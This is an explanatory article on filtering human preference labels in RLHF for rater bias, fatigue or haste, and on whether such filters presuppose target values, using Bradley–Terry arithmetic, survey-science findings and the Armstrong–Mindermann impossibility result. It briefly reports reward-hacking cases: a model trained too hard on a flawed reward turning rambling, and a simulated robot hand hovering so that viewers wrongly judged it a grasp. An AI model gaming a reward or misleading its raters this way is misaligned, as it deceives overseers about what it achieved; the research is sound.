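# Filtering human feedback labels for bias, fatigue or haste without presupposing the target values

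## Human feedback labels and how they are filtered

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of what the models produce. Typically, a rater (also called an annotator, labeler or judge) reads two answers to the same question and records which is better. This record is called a preference label, as is a score given to a single answer. The developer uses many thousands of labels to build a measure of what people want from the model, then trains the model to do well on that measure. The target values are the values or preferences the developer hopes to capture this way.

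Raters get tired, hurry, skim and are swayed by irrelevant things, so developers filter their labels. A filter is any rule that removes or gives less weight to labels, raters or whole items on grounds of quality. But the labels are also the developer's evidence about the target values, so a rule about which labels to trust can unintentionally determine which values the model ends up with.

### From a judgement to a trained model

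Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe in three steps. First, the developer takes a language model that can only continue text and trains it on worked examples until it answers questions. Next, raters compare answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Finally, the reward model scores new answers from the language model, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which set the pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third.

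The comparisons come mostly from paid crowdworkers. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) found that nearly all the studies it surveyed relied on them, through marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk or firms such as Scale AI. In an early interface at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, a rater talked with the model, saw two candidate replies and marked a preference on an eight-point scale. The scale has no midpoint, so a rater who sees no difference must still favor one reply. Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous models, does allow a tie. Few designs let a rater report that neither answer is good, which Kirk and colleagues think may be a particular problem when the question is about harm. Whatever the scale, developers usually reduce the response to one bit, chosen or rejected, before training, which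 discards how strong the preference was.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the reward, for a question and an answer together. To fit it, developers need an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. Most of them borrow one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on A's lead in reward:

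P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards, and β, the rationality parameter, expresses how closely choices follow the difference between them. If A's reward is one point higher than B's, the formula predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time when β is 1 and 62% of the time when β is 0.5. When β is 0, it gives 50% whatever the rewards. Developers typically use one fixed β for every label. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that this assumes all raters are equally reliable and their mistakes are random noise.

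Fitting means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each label the developer computes a loss, −log P(chosen over rejected), and adjusts the reward model to bring the total down. The slope of that loss shows how hard a single label pulls on the gap between the two rewards:

pull = β × (1 − P(chosen over rejected))

The bracketed term is large when the choice was improbable under the current rewards. It never exceeds 1, so a label's pull on the rewards never exceeds β. Suppose a careless rater picked B on an item where the rest of the data puts A's reward three points above B's. The label's pull towards B is 0.95 at β = 1 and 0.06 at β = 0.1, and at β = 0 the label has no effect. A developer can therefore discount a suspect label by lowering its β, as Horter and colleagues do for choices that look biased.

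Lowering β for a label is not quite the same as giving the label less weight. Once the reward model favors the label's preferred response by two points, a β of 0.5 has a slightly stronger effect on training than a β of 1 (0.13 against 0.12), because the flatter curve takes longer to level off. The labels' relative weights change only when β differs between them, since lowering it equally for every label just stretches the scale of the rewards.

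In the last step, the language model writes answers to new questions, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm repeatedly shifts the language model towards the answers that scored well. A penalty limits how far it moves from the starting model. (Many authors, including Lambert, also write the strength of that penalty as β, which is unrelated to the other use of the letter.) But the reward only approximates what people want, and training too hard on it produces behaviour that scores well but that people don't want. If the raters' habits gave long answers a slightly higher reward, the finished model may ramble in all its answers. Direct Preference Optimization, a popular shortcut from 2023, trains on the pairs themselves without a separate reward model, so it inherits the same flaws in the labels.

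### How much human labels still matter

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. In mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, so developers can reward the model for passing the check without human ratings. AI models also do much of the comparing that human raters used to do. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisier but less biased than AI data. The exact mix of human and AI feedback used for the latest models is not public.

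Developers still use human labels. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) lists "preference selection" first among the tasks that crowd workers do to improve its models. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, where a program can seldom check what counts as acceptable. Evaluation has also become a business. Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within eight months of launching its paid testing service, according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*.

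### What a label record contains

Besides the rater's choice, a rating platform can log how long the rater took, how far into the session the item came, which answer appeared on the left of the screen, who the rater was, and whether they had seen the item before. This is process evidence, which is information about how a label was produced rather than what the rater chose. It is useful for filtering because a developer can use it to question a label without looking at which answer the label favors.

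Public datasets seldom include the information needed to filter labels for bias, fatigue or haste. *Value Imprint* (2024), an audit of the human values in RLHF datasets, used records made up of a user's question, a chosen answer and a rejected one, and added a value category to each. Ghafouri and colleagues studied whether raters agree with themselves, and could not use the more common datasets because these lack repeated items, variations in wording and information about time. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Outsiders can rarely rerun a developer's filter and see what it removed.

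### Raters, labels and items

The coarsest filters remove all of a rater's labels. A developer mixes in gold questions, which have a pre-set answer, and drops every rater who misses too many of them, losing their good labels along with the bad. A more selective filter removes individual labels. It might discard any comparison that took under three seconds and keep the rest of that rater's session.

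Filters on items remove a question together with every label on it, often because raters disagreed. Ghafouri and colleagues describe removing or down-weighting such items as current practice. Once a contested question is removed, the reward model has no direct evidence about it but still scores any answer to it by extrapolating from easier cases. Companies also discard labels in bulk. In a typical six-week contract of about $500,000, Lambert expects a larger share of the early deliveries than of the later ones to be discarded for quality problems, while the buyer and the vendor are still working out what they want.

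To delete suspect labels, the developer has to pick a cut-off, and a label just past it counts for nothing. Down-weighting keeps the label but multiplies its loss by a number between 0 and 1, or lowers its β. A label with a weight of 0.5 counts as half a vote. Down-weighting is less drastic when the developer is unsure about a label, but it is no more neutral than deletion. If the suspect labels lean one way, down-weighting them shifts the total the other way (a selection effect), though by less than deletion would.

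### Random and systematic error

Bad labels can do more damage when they consistently favor one kind of answer than when they are random. Suppose raters compare a short answer, A, with a longer one, B, and 70% of careful raters prefer A. If 30% of all labels come from people who click at random, half of those clicks land on A, so A still wins with 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 64%, of the labels. If those people always pick the longer answer instead, A gets only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, and the reward model learns that B is better.

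| Labels | Share for A | A's fitted lead in reward (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful raters only | 70% | 0.85 |
| 30% random clicks | 64% | 0.58 |
| 30% always choose the longer answer | 49% | −0.04 |

Random clicks shrink A's lead, but on average they cannot reverse it, however many there are. The developer can recover the lost precision by collecting a little over twice as many labels. More labels do not correct for raters who pick by length, and only make the wrong result more certain. These raters can flip this item with just under 29% of the labels, and 17% is enough on a closer question where careful raters split 60 to 40. Random clicks also cause bias if they are concentrated on certain items, such as tedious ones. They would shrink the leads on those items and leave the rest intact, so the reward model would undervalue whatever the tedious items were about.

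Real labels give some reason to expect that less consistent raters lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters by how consistently they judged similar prompts. The less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Random noise around a shared opinion would not easily explain this gap. But the gap alone doesn't show whether the less consistent raters made errors in one direction or whether people with more permissive views also happen to be less consistent.

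### Four grounds for distrust

Inattention is labelling without taking in the question, the instructions or the answers. Haste is when a rater who is paying attention decides before weighing enough of the evidence (psychologists often describe this with a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up to a threshold). Fatigue is a decline in the quality of a rater's judgement caused by the work already done. Bias is a consistent shift in judgement in one direction, caused by something that should not count, such as an answer's length or its place on the screen.

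Bias, fatigue and haste overlap. People under time pressure are more prone to cognitive biases, as Horter and colleagues note, and a tired rater may click at random or always click on the left. The "ought" in the definition of bias causes more difficulty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists fatigue, culture, expertise and interface design together as things that human judgements vary with. Hardly anyone would want a model to learn from its raters' fatigue, but their culture may be what the developer set out to capture.

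In a hypothetical set of 1,000 labels comparing the short answer, A, with the long one, B, A gets 490 votes and B gets 510. The developer correctly suspects that some raters reward length for its own sake. Of the votes for B, 300 come from people who always pick the longer answer, and 210 come from people who read both and thought the longer one explained more. If the dataset records only the choices, the developer can't tell these two groups apart. Keeping every label lets B win narrowly, while discarding all the votes for B as length bias makes A win unanimously and removes 210 considered opinions. The developer can recover the true split of 70 to 30 in favor of A only if something other than the choice separates the two groups. Time taken might do so, unless the people who sincerely like long answers also read quickly.

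## What it means for a filter to presuppose values

A developer who discards every vote for the longer answer has plainly decided what the model should learn. Most filters are less blunt, and it takes three separate questions to find out whether one of them builds in particular values:

- Does the filter's decision depend on which option the rater chose?
- Does the filter remove people who hold one view more often than people who hold another?
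- Does the reason for distrusting the label rest on a view of what raters ought to prefer?

### The swap test

To find out whether a filter depends on the choice, take a label, reverse the rater's choice, and leave all the process evidence as it was. Then run the filter again. If it keeps the label one way round and drops it the other, or gives it a different weight, the filter uses a content criterion. In symbols, a filter that assigns each label a weight w passes the swap test if

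w(A chosen, e) = w(B chosen, e)

for every possible set of process evidence e. A rule that discards comparisons made in under three seconds passes, because a two-second label for A is still a two-second label when it becomes a label for B.

Filters that rely on a second model's opinion generally presuppose values. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, includes one in which a language model judges each pair and the developer keeps the pair only if the model picks the same answer as the rater. Reversing the rater's choice would therefore reverse the decision. Two other methods remove a set fraction of the pairs, and they worked best in the benchmark when that fraction was between 20% and 30%. But one of the benchmark's measures of success was average reward, which itself depends on a standard for what makes an answer good.

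Attention checks are a less obvious case. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2015), in *Methods to Identify Inattentive Respondents*, describe a survey item that asks for a favorite color, below a paragraph telling readers to ignore the question and select both red and green. The filter depends on what people select there, but neither their real favorite color nor their choices on the rest of the survey affect which answer is right. A gold question about which of two answers is better is different if the pre-set answer is a matter of preference, because one choice on that item can then decide what happens to all the rater's other labels. A developer should therefore swap the answers to gold questions as well as the ordinary labels.

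Reversing a rater's choice by moving the click from left to right would break up a run of left clicks, so a filter against raters who always click left would seem to fail the test. It is better to leave the click on the left and swap the two answers. This also reverses the choice, but it keeps the run intact, so the filter passes.

Labelers' choices can also influence a filter through the way a developer selects its rule. Schmidt, Dost and Maier (2019), in *Filtering Survey Responses from Crowdsourcing Platforms*, warn that survey researchers pick their filters and thresholds ad hoc, which allows them to keep whichever version gives the result they wanted. Three-second and five-second cut-offs both pass the swap test, but a developer who tries both and keeps the one that produces the more agreeable reward model has let the labelers' choices influence the filter.

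### Uneven removal

A filter that passes the swap test can still change the balance of opinion. Suppose N raters compare A with B, and a share p of them prefer A. The filter keeps a fraction k1 of the labels for A and a fraction k2 of the labels for B. That leaves p·N·k1 labels for A and (1 − p)·N·k2 for B. N cancels out, and A's share of what is left is

surviving share = p·k1 / (p·k1 + (1 − p)·k2)

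If 40 out of 100 raters prefer A, and the filter keeps 90% of their labels but only 60% of the other raters' labels, 36 labels remain on each side. The filter has turned a clear minority into a tie, and no one could detect this from the 72 remaining labels alone.

Dividing A's surviving labels by B's gives a simpler version:

odds after = odds before × k1/k2

So the filter's effect on the result depends only on the ratio of the two fractions. Throwing away half the labels on each side reduces precision but does not shift the result. In the example, the ratio of 1.5 turns odds of 40 to 60 into even odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β at 1, A's fitted lead in reward on this pair is the natural logarithm of the odds. The filter therefore adds ln(1.5), or about 0.41, to A's lead, whatever the raters originally thought. Down-weighting works the same way, with k1 and k2 as average weights.

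A filter that removes few labels can't shift the result much. If it removes 5% of the labels, all of them for B, A's share rises from 40% to only 42%. If it removes 28%, as in the example, A's share could reach 56%. Schmidt and colleagues found that many simple survey filters improved the results only after removing a third or even two-thirds of the participants, and removing that many could shift the result much more.

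*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) measured the shift on real data by running three common spam filters on two datasets that identify the spammers. In one, 19 of the 123 people who rated language for harm were spammers. In the other, 40 of the 207 crowdworkers who answered survey questions about their work were spammers. All three filters score raters by their answers alone, so they fail the swap test. Removing fewer than 5% of the raters worked best. When more were removed, every filter moved the average label away from the genuine raters' average, often because it removed people who disagreed with the majority and left spammers in.

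Filters that ignore the choice can also remove more people from some groups than others, because attention varies with age, education and other traits. In the surveys by Berinsky and colleagues, about 60 to 70% of respondents passed a given attention check. Women and older people were more likely to pay attention, and Black respondents were less likely. *Surviving the screens* (Blatte and Schaffner, 2026) describes a climate survey in which nearly 58% of respondents failed the check. Those who failed differed from the main sample on five attitudes, as well as in education and the size of their town. Inattention may have caused some of that difference, since careless clicking changes the attitudes a survey records. But if some of it is real, dropping everyone who failed would change the survey's findings about climate opinion.

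### The reason for distrust

A reason for discarding a label can sound like a point about quality and still depend on a view about values. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, define noise as unwanted variation that obscures the true label of an item. This definition works well when there is a true label. For example, a wrong count of how often the name Susan appears in a document is an error whoever makes it. But Kraus and Kroll expect people judging whether a remark is sexist to draw on their own beliefs and experiences, and they hold that no single label is correct. A developer has to decide what the answer should have been before calling any of those judgments noise.

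In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) presuppose values in a method for training reward models on noisy labels. They assume that each answer has a true preference, for or against, which the recorded label sometimes flips. In one illustration, one answer offers practical help and the other empathy and reassurance. They suppose that the true preference is for practical help, so the votes of raters who value emotional validation count as noise. Yet they also write that both answers are appropriate and that neither practical help nor empathy always matters more.

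Their equation shows where the decision about values comes in. Let t be the true rate of approval for an answer, μ the chance that a true approval turns into a recorded disapproval, and ν the chance of the opposite error. Then

recorded approval = (1 − μ − ν)·t + ν

Suppose 60% of raters approve of the reassuring answer. If the noise rates μ and ν are both zero, t is 60%. If the answer is truly bad, t is zero and ν is 60%, so most of the raters were wrong. Both readings fit the record perfectly, an instance of the broader result that behaviour alone does not determine a person's values. Pan and colleagues accept that noise rates generally cannot be worked out from noisy labels. They calibrate their method on a small set of "clean" labels, which a developer might get from expert auditing or repeated labelling. In practice, whoever supplies the clean labels decides whether the 60% were mistaken.

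The word "bias" causes similar trouble. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) separate its statistical sense, distance from the correct value, from its everyday sense, prejudice. If a developer treats the average label as correct, anyone far from the average is statistically biased by definition, but not necessarily prejudiced. A rater who belongs to the community under discussion may understand a remark better than the other raters, in which case the average label may be the one that reflects prejudice.

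Some limits on acceptable answers are unavoidable. In an example from the same paper, a painting of a bird can reasonably be labeled "painting" or "bird" but not "cat". Fleisig and colleagues worry that developers often leave such limits unstated, which makes them hard to find and harder to dispute. They recommend stating the limits openly and documenting both the filters and the reasons for discarding data.

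### Hard cases

| Filter | Depends on the choice? | Removes unevenly? | Assumes what raters ought to prefer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop comparisons that take over three minutes | No | Yes, if slow readers have different preferences | No |
| Drop raters who mostly use the ends of the scale | On its strength, not its direction | Yes, if one side feels more strongly | Depends on the reason given |
| Drop anyone who prefers flattery | Yes | Yes | Yes |
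| Drop users of companion apps as too fond of flattery | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Drop votes for an answer that gets a requested meeting time wrong | Yes | Yes | Only that the user's request matters |

A developer might impose the three-minute limit to catch raters who have wandered off, but it would also catch people reading slowly in a second language. Suppose 70 of 100 raters are first-language readers, and 40% of them prefer A, the more plainly worded answer. Among the 30 second-language readers, 80% prefer A, so A wins overall with 52 votes. If the limit keeps 95% of the labels from first-language readers and 50% of those from second-language readers, A's share falls to 47% and B wins. The limit reverses the result even though the developer never looked at which answer anyone chose and had no opinion about plain wording. If the records include each rater's first language, the developer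 can correct this by counting each remaining second-language label 1.9 times, because the limit removed votes for A and B at the same rate within each group.

The swap test misses a problem with the rule about the ends of the scale. On an eight-point scale, reversing a choice turns an 8 into a 1, which is just as extreme, so the rule passes. But changing the 8 to a 5 would change the rule's decision. For ratings, a developer needs to try every other answer on the scale, not only the reversed one. If most raters mildly like an answer and a minority find it intolerable, the rule will also remove the minority's ratings more often.

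A rule that removes extreme answers presupposes values if the argument for it is that sensible people hold moderate views. The argument could instead be that careless people click on the ends of the scale, which is a factual claim that the evidence only partly supports. In the spam-filter experiments, Fleisig and colleagues found that most spammers' answers looked much like everyone else's. The spammers who did stand out tended to repeat the same answer, which need not be an extreme one. The rule would miss someone who always clicks the most common answer.

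A rule that excludes raters who like flattery is a decision about the target values, even if the developer has good reasons not to want a model that flatters people. Calling it quality control makes it harder to challenge. The rule also removes these raters' labels on every other subject, so if they tend to like warmth in answers to grieving users, the model will learn less of that too. Excluding users of companion apps for the same reason also rests on a view about what people should like, even though it passes the swap test and may not change the result on a coding question.

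The meeting-time rule comes from an example from Pan and colleagues, in which an answer changes a requested time from 10 AM to 2 PM. Rejecting votes for that answer fails the swap test and removes votes for only one side. But the rule assumes little more than that the model should do what the user asked, which few people would dispute.

### When one view really does come from carelessness

A good filter should sometimes remove one answer at a higher rate than another. Suppose 5% of respondents click yes or no at random, and 2% of the rest, who answer carefully, hold some rare view. Out of 1,000 people, 950 are careful, and 19 of them say yes. Of the 50 who click at random, 25 say yes. The survey result is then 4.4%, over twice the true figure, and most of the yes answers are meaningless. A perfect filter would keep 43% of the yes answers and 97% of the no answers, bringing the result back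 to 2%. A filter that removed both at the same rate would leave it at 4.4%.

Real surveys show something similar. Blatte and Schaffner studied a large American election survey after the polling firm had removed the least attentive respondents. On a given pair of questions, 4 to 6% of the remaining respondents still supported two incompatible policies, such as always allowing abortion and making it illegal in all circumstances. People who said yes to a question identifying them as members of a small minority were significantly more likely to do this. *A Statistical Framework to Engage the Problem of Disengaged Survey Respondents* (Tyler, Grimmer and Westwood, 2024) reanalysed recent studies of support for political violence in the United States and got lower estimates after accounting for disengaged respondents. Careless answers can also obscure genuine minority opinion. In simulations for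 *NUTMEG* (2025), a method for telling disagreement from spam, estimates of minority opinion became less accurate as spam increased.

The case for uneven removal assumes, however, that the removed labels were careless and that the people who gave them would, with proper attention, have answered much like the people who remain. Tyler and colleagues show that excluding everyone who fails an attention check can bias the result, both through errors in the check and by changing who is left in the sample. Alvarez, Atkeson and colleagues (2019), in *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents*, found inattention more common among the young and the less educated. Dropping inattentive young people removes their careless answers, but it also gives less weight to what young people think when they do read the question.

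Statisticians treat this as a problem of missing data. A developer may still have the discarded labels on file. What is missing is the judgement those raters would have given if they had paid attention. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, use a classification that Rubin introduced in 1976:

- Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a value being missing has nothing to do with the values themselves. Deleting labels by lottery would have this effect.
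- Data are missing at random if that chance depends only on things the analyst has observed. The three-minute limit fits this description when the developer has recorded each rater's first language.
- Data are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing values even after the analyst has allowed for everything observed. The same limit becomes an example when nobody recorded the language.

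Data missing not at random are the hardest to handle because the analyst lacks the values that would reveal the problem. In the earlier example, the filter removed 4 labels for A and 24 for B, leaving 36 on each side. Those 72 remaining labels fit two explanations equally well. The removed raters may have been careless and would have split evenly had they read the answers, in which case opinion is tied and the filter has corrected the result. Or they may have meant what they chose, in which case the true split is 40 to 60 and the filter has created a false tie.

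Molenberghs and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Any model of data missing not at random has one part that describes the observed values and the pattern of gaps, and another that predicts the missing values from the observed ones. An analyst can test only the first part against the observed data. If the analyst replaces the second part with the prediction a missing-at-random model would make, the new model will fit the observed data exactly as well but predict different missing values. The analyst can use fit to favor one explanation over the other only within a family of models they have already decided to trust.

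Reading the discarded labels does not settle the question either, because a careless vote for B looks the same as a sincere one. Attention checks help somewhat, but Li (2022) notes that earlier studies had no ground truth to judge them against and relied on indirect measures of whether they worked. To defend an uneven filter, a developer needs evidence from outside the surviving labels, such as the answers some of the removed raters give when shown the same comparison again with time to read it.

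## Whether error can be told apart from values

When a rater changes an answer after a slower second look, the two answers alone don't show that the first was a mistake, even if the second seems more trustworthy. The rater may have answered honestly at first, then used the extra time to think of a more respectable choice. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved more generally that an observer can't work out what a person wants from any amount of behaviour without also assuming something about the person's wants or how the person acts on them.

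### Any values fit any behaviour

The proof comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and tries to infer their reward function, a score for every action in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann split the person into two parts. The reward function R is what the person wants. The planner p is whatever turns those wants into actions, including all the person's skill, laziness and bias. Together they produce the policy π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation:

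p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer sees only the policy π but knows all of it, so collecting more data can't help. The observer has to find the right planner and reward function among all the pairs that produce π.

Any reward function fits any policy π if it is paired with a planner that outputs π regardless of the reward function it receives. For example, a rater who always chooses the well-spelled answer could prefer spelling mistakes but consistently fail to choose them.

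Armstrong and Mindermann describe three especially simple pairs of this kind, which they call degenerate. For a rater, they look like this:

| How the rater chooses | What the rater values | What it would mean for a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the recorded choices whatever her values are | Nothing | The labels hold no values to learn |
| Always picks what she values most | Exactly what she picked | There are no errors to remove |
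| Always picks what she values least | The opposite of what she picked | Every label is an error |

Even a reasonable description of a rater's errors and values has a mirror image that predicts the same behavior. Suppose the planner p describes her errors and the reward function R describes her values. Define −p as the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p paired with −R produces the same policy as p paired with R, because the two minus signs cancel. Similarly, the Bradley–Terry model makes the same predictions for a rater who values A one point more than B with a β of 1 as for a rater who values A one point less than B with a β of −1. Developers exclude the mirror image by assuming that β is positive, meaning that raters tend to choose what they like. Few people would object to this assumption, but it can't be confirmed from labels, however many are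 collected.

Armstrong and Mindermann liken the result to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. In practice, the result also means that if an AI system acts for someone whose reward function could be anything, whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best achievable reward by at least half the worst possible shortfall.

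### Why simpler explanations are no better

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This preference seems like it should rule out the theory that someone loves misspelling but is totally incompetent at it. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both the planner and the reward function.

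Running a planner on a reward function that fits with it produces the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than a program for the policy alone. Each degenerate pair is little more than the policy with a few lines added, such as "value whatever this policy does", so these pairs are among the simplest explanations available. The mirror image of a sensible pair needs only two extra minus signs, so simplicity can't separate someone's values from their exact opposite.

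A sensible pair is probably longer than the degenerate ones because it has to specify which choices are errors and how large the errors are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of these people's values would have to include the size of the effect for each product and each person.

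This last step is a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible pair. The other results depend on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. They hold for any language that can express simple operations, such as changing a sign, in a short program. Simplicity still fails as a criterion when it counts the program's running time as well as its length.

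### The tired rater

Suppose a rater compares pairs in which one answer is more accurate and the other is warmer. She picks the warmer answer 30% of the time in her first hour and 60% in her fourth. She may value accuracy but check facts less carefully by the fourth hour, because checking takes effort and warmth is obvious at a glance. Or she may have preferred warmth from the start, but at first made an effort to choose as she thought a serious rater should.

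The Bradley–Terry model can express both explanations. Let v be the extra reward she actually gives to warmth, and let d be a distortion that depends on the hour. With β = 1, she picks the warmer answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(v + d))).

| Explanation | v | d in hour 1 | d in hour 4 | Predicted warm choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She values accuracy and slips | −0.85 | 0 | +1.25 | 30%, then 60% |
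| She values warmth and stops hiding it | +0.41 | −1.25 | 0 | 30%, then 60% |

Any other value of v would also fit the rater's choices if they were distorted in the right way. The developer can see that a long session changes her choices, but can't tell at which hour they reflect her values.

A rule that drops every label made after the third hour passes the swap test but still affects what the model learns. If the developer has equal numbers of labels from hours one and four, the warmer response is chosen in 30% of the remaining labels when the late ones are dropped, and in 60% when the early ones are dropped. Keeping all the labels gives 45%, which is no more neutral, because it treats both hours as equally good evidence.

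### Whether every filter assumes values

From here it is a short step to the claim that no filter is free of value assumptions:

1. A filter against error removes choices because they misrepresent what the rater values.
2. The choices alone fit any account of what the rater values.
3. So the developer has to assume something about which choices, or which conditions of choosing, show the rater's values.
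4. An assumption of that kind is a value assumption.
5. So every filter against error contains a value assumption.

The first premise is true by definition, although it leaves out filters with other purposes, such as deleting labels at random to save money. Armstrong and Mindermann proved the second, and the third follows. The fourth is the weak one, because a "value assumption" can be either a view about which answer is better or a view about when to trust people's choices. "Rested raters show their values better than tired ones" is a view about trust. It happens to favor accuracy in the example, but a developer could adopt it before collecting any labels, and people who disagree about warmth could all accept it. So the argument shows that every filter against error needs some assumption that the choices can't justify, but not that every filter needs a view about what raters ought to prefer.

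People judge each other's mistakes every day and mostly agree, so some would object that the problem is artificial. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people agree, and conclude that they must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, which the two call normative assumptions. Widespread agreement makes a filter easier to defend, but it has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If a developer's staff all come from one place, they may not notice that their idea of an obvious mistake isn't shared elsewhere.

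Weak assumptions may be enough to tell error from values when combined with plenty of data, but the result can depend on when the labels were collected. Suppose a rater picks the accurate answer over the warmer one in 70% of her early labels and 40% of her late ones, and the developer assumes only that she picks what she values more than half the time. With equal numbers of early and late labels, she picks the accurate answer 55% of the time overall, which supports the view that she values accuracy and sometimes slips. If longer shifts produce three late labels for every early one, she picks the warmer answer 52.5% of the time, and the same assumption supports the view that she values warmth instead.

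Developers can also use evidence other than people's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet in a poker game. Two opposite motives explain her call equally well. She may want the money and think her cards look strong, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read the code to see whether it calls when her chance of winning is above or below one half, provided the variables mean what their names suggest.

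Nobody can directly inspect how a rater makes her judgments, but a screen recording might show that she stopped opening the sources after the third hour. That would suggest she had become less careful. Treating this as error still requires assuming that she would have wanted to know what the sources said, but this is a far weaker assumption than that accuracy matters more than warmth.

### Learning a rater's errors

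If developers can't agree on how people go wrong, they could try to learn it from data. To avoid assuming the wrong bias in advance, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate the planner, then inferred the reward from behaviour. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who blames impatience rather than an optimistic forecast might wrongly conclude that the student enjoys writing at night.

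The method still assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out that the person has the opposite values and consistently acts against them, so the method also assumes either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

Tests of the method used simulated people moving around small grids with rewards on some squares. Some were short-sighted, some overconfident and some easily tempted. The score was the reward a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred reward function, as a share of the maximum possible.

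| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the person is optimal apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. Without the optimal start, the method was useless at finding rewards but better at predicting behaviour. For people who really were optimal, it predicted 72% of their moves on new grids, compared with 64% with the optimal start. A developer choosing the model by predictive accuracy would therefore have chosen the one that had learned almost nothing about what these people wanted.

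Learning the planner with a neural network also reduced performance. When the person was optimal, the network recovered about 87% of the reward, compared with 98% for an exact planning formula. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the gain from learning biases, and that developers would need to combine data with some knowledge of human error. Their experiments involved no real people.

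The version with known rewards is the most useful for labels. A developer could include factual gold questions throughout a session, since it is safe to assume that the rater wants to answer these correctly. If she starts choosing warm but false answers in the fourth hour, the developer can estimate how much her judgment has slipped and correct her other late labels accordingly. If her accuracy on the gold questions does not fall, there is less reason to think her judgment has slipped. The correction assumes that she makes the same errors on both kinds of question, but Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases for different tasks.

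### Learning what a rater believed

Some labels are wrong because people judge soundly but are mistaken about what happened. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered between the ball and the camera, and the viewers approved because it looked like a grasp. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating that approval as a judgement of what the viewers believed they saw, which makes it good evidence that people want the hand to grasp the ball.

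In Lang and Forré's model, a rater scores an answer by adding up the features she believes it has, each multiplied by how much she values it. Suppose she gives 5 points to a warm answer that she believes is accurate, and 2 points to an equally warm answer that she knows is inaccurate. Warmth is then worth 2 to her and accuracy 3. If the developer finds that the first answer contains an error she missed, that answer is worth only 2 by her own values, and the developer can correct the label instead of deleting it. But if she had believed that every answer was both warm and accurate, the developer would learn only that the two features together are worth 5. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

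The developer needs to know which features the rater cares about and what she believed about each answer. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by allowing a broader model, as long as it can represent every set of values and scores that the true model could. They suggest building it from internal representations of large AI models but have not tested this. They also assume that scores follow from beliefs and values, so their approach does not cover a rater who hides her values.

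Their idea still suggests asking the tired rater whether she knew that the warmer answer was wrong. If she thought both answers were accurate, her choice shows only that she likes warmth when accuracy is equal. If she knew about the error and chose the warmer answer anyway, she may care more about warmth than accuracy.

An error can reveal more about a person's values than a rational choice would. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone who can either move away from a dangerous hole or accept the danger to reach one of two rewards. A rational person moves away whichever reward they value more, so their choice doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist underestimates the danger and heads for the reward they value more. A filter that deleted the optimist's choice as a mistake would remove the only evidence of that preference.

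### Rawls's considered judgements

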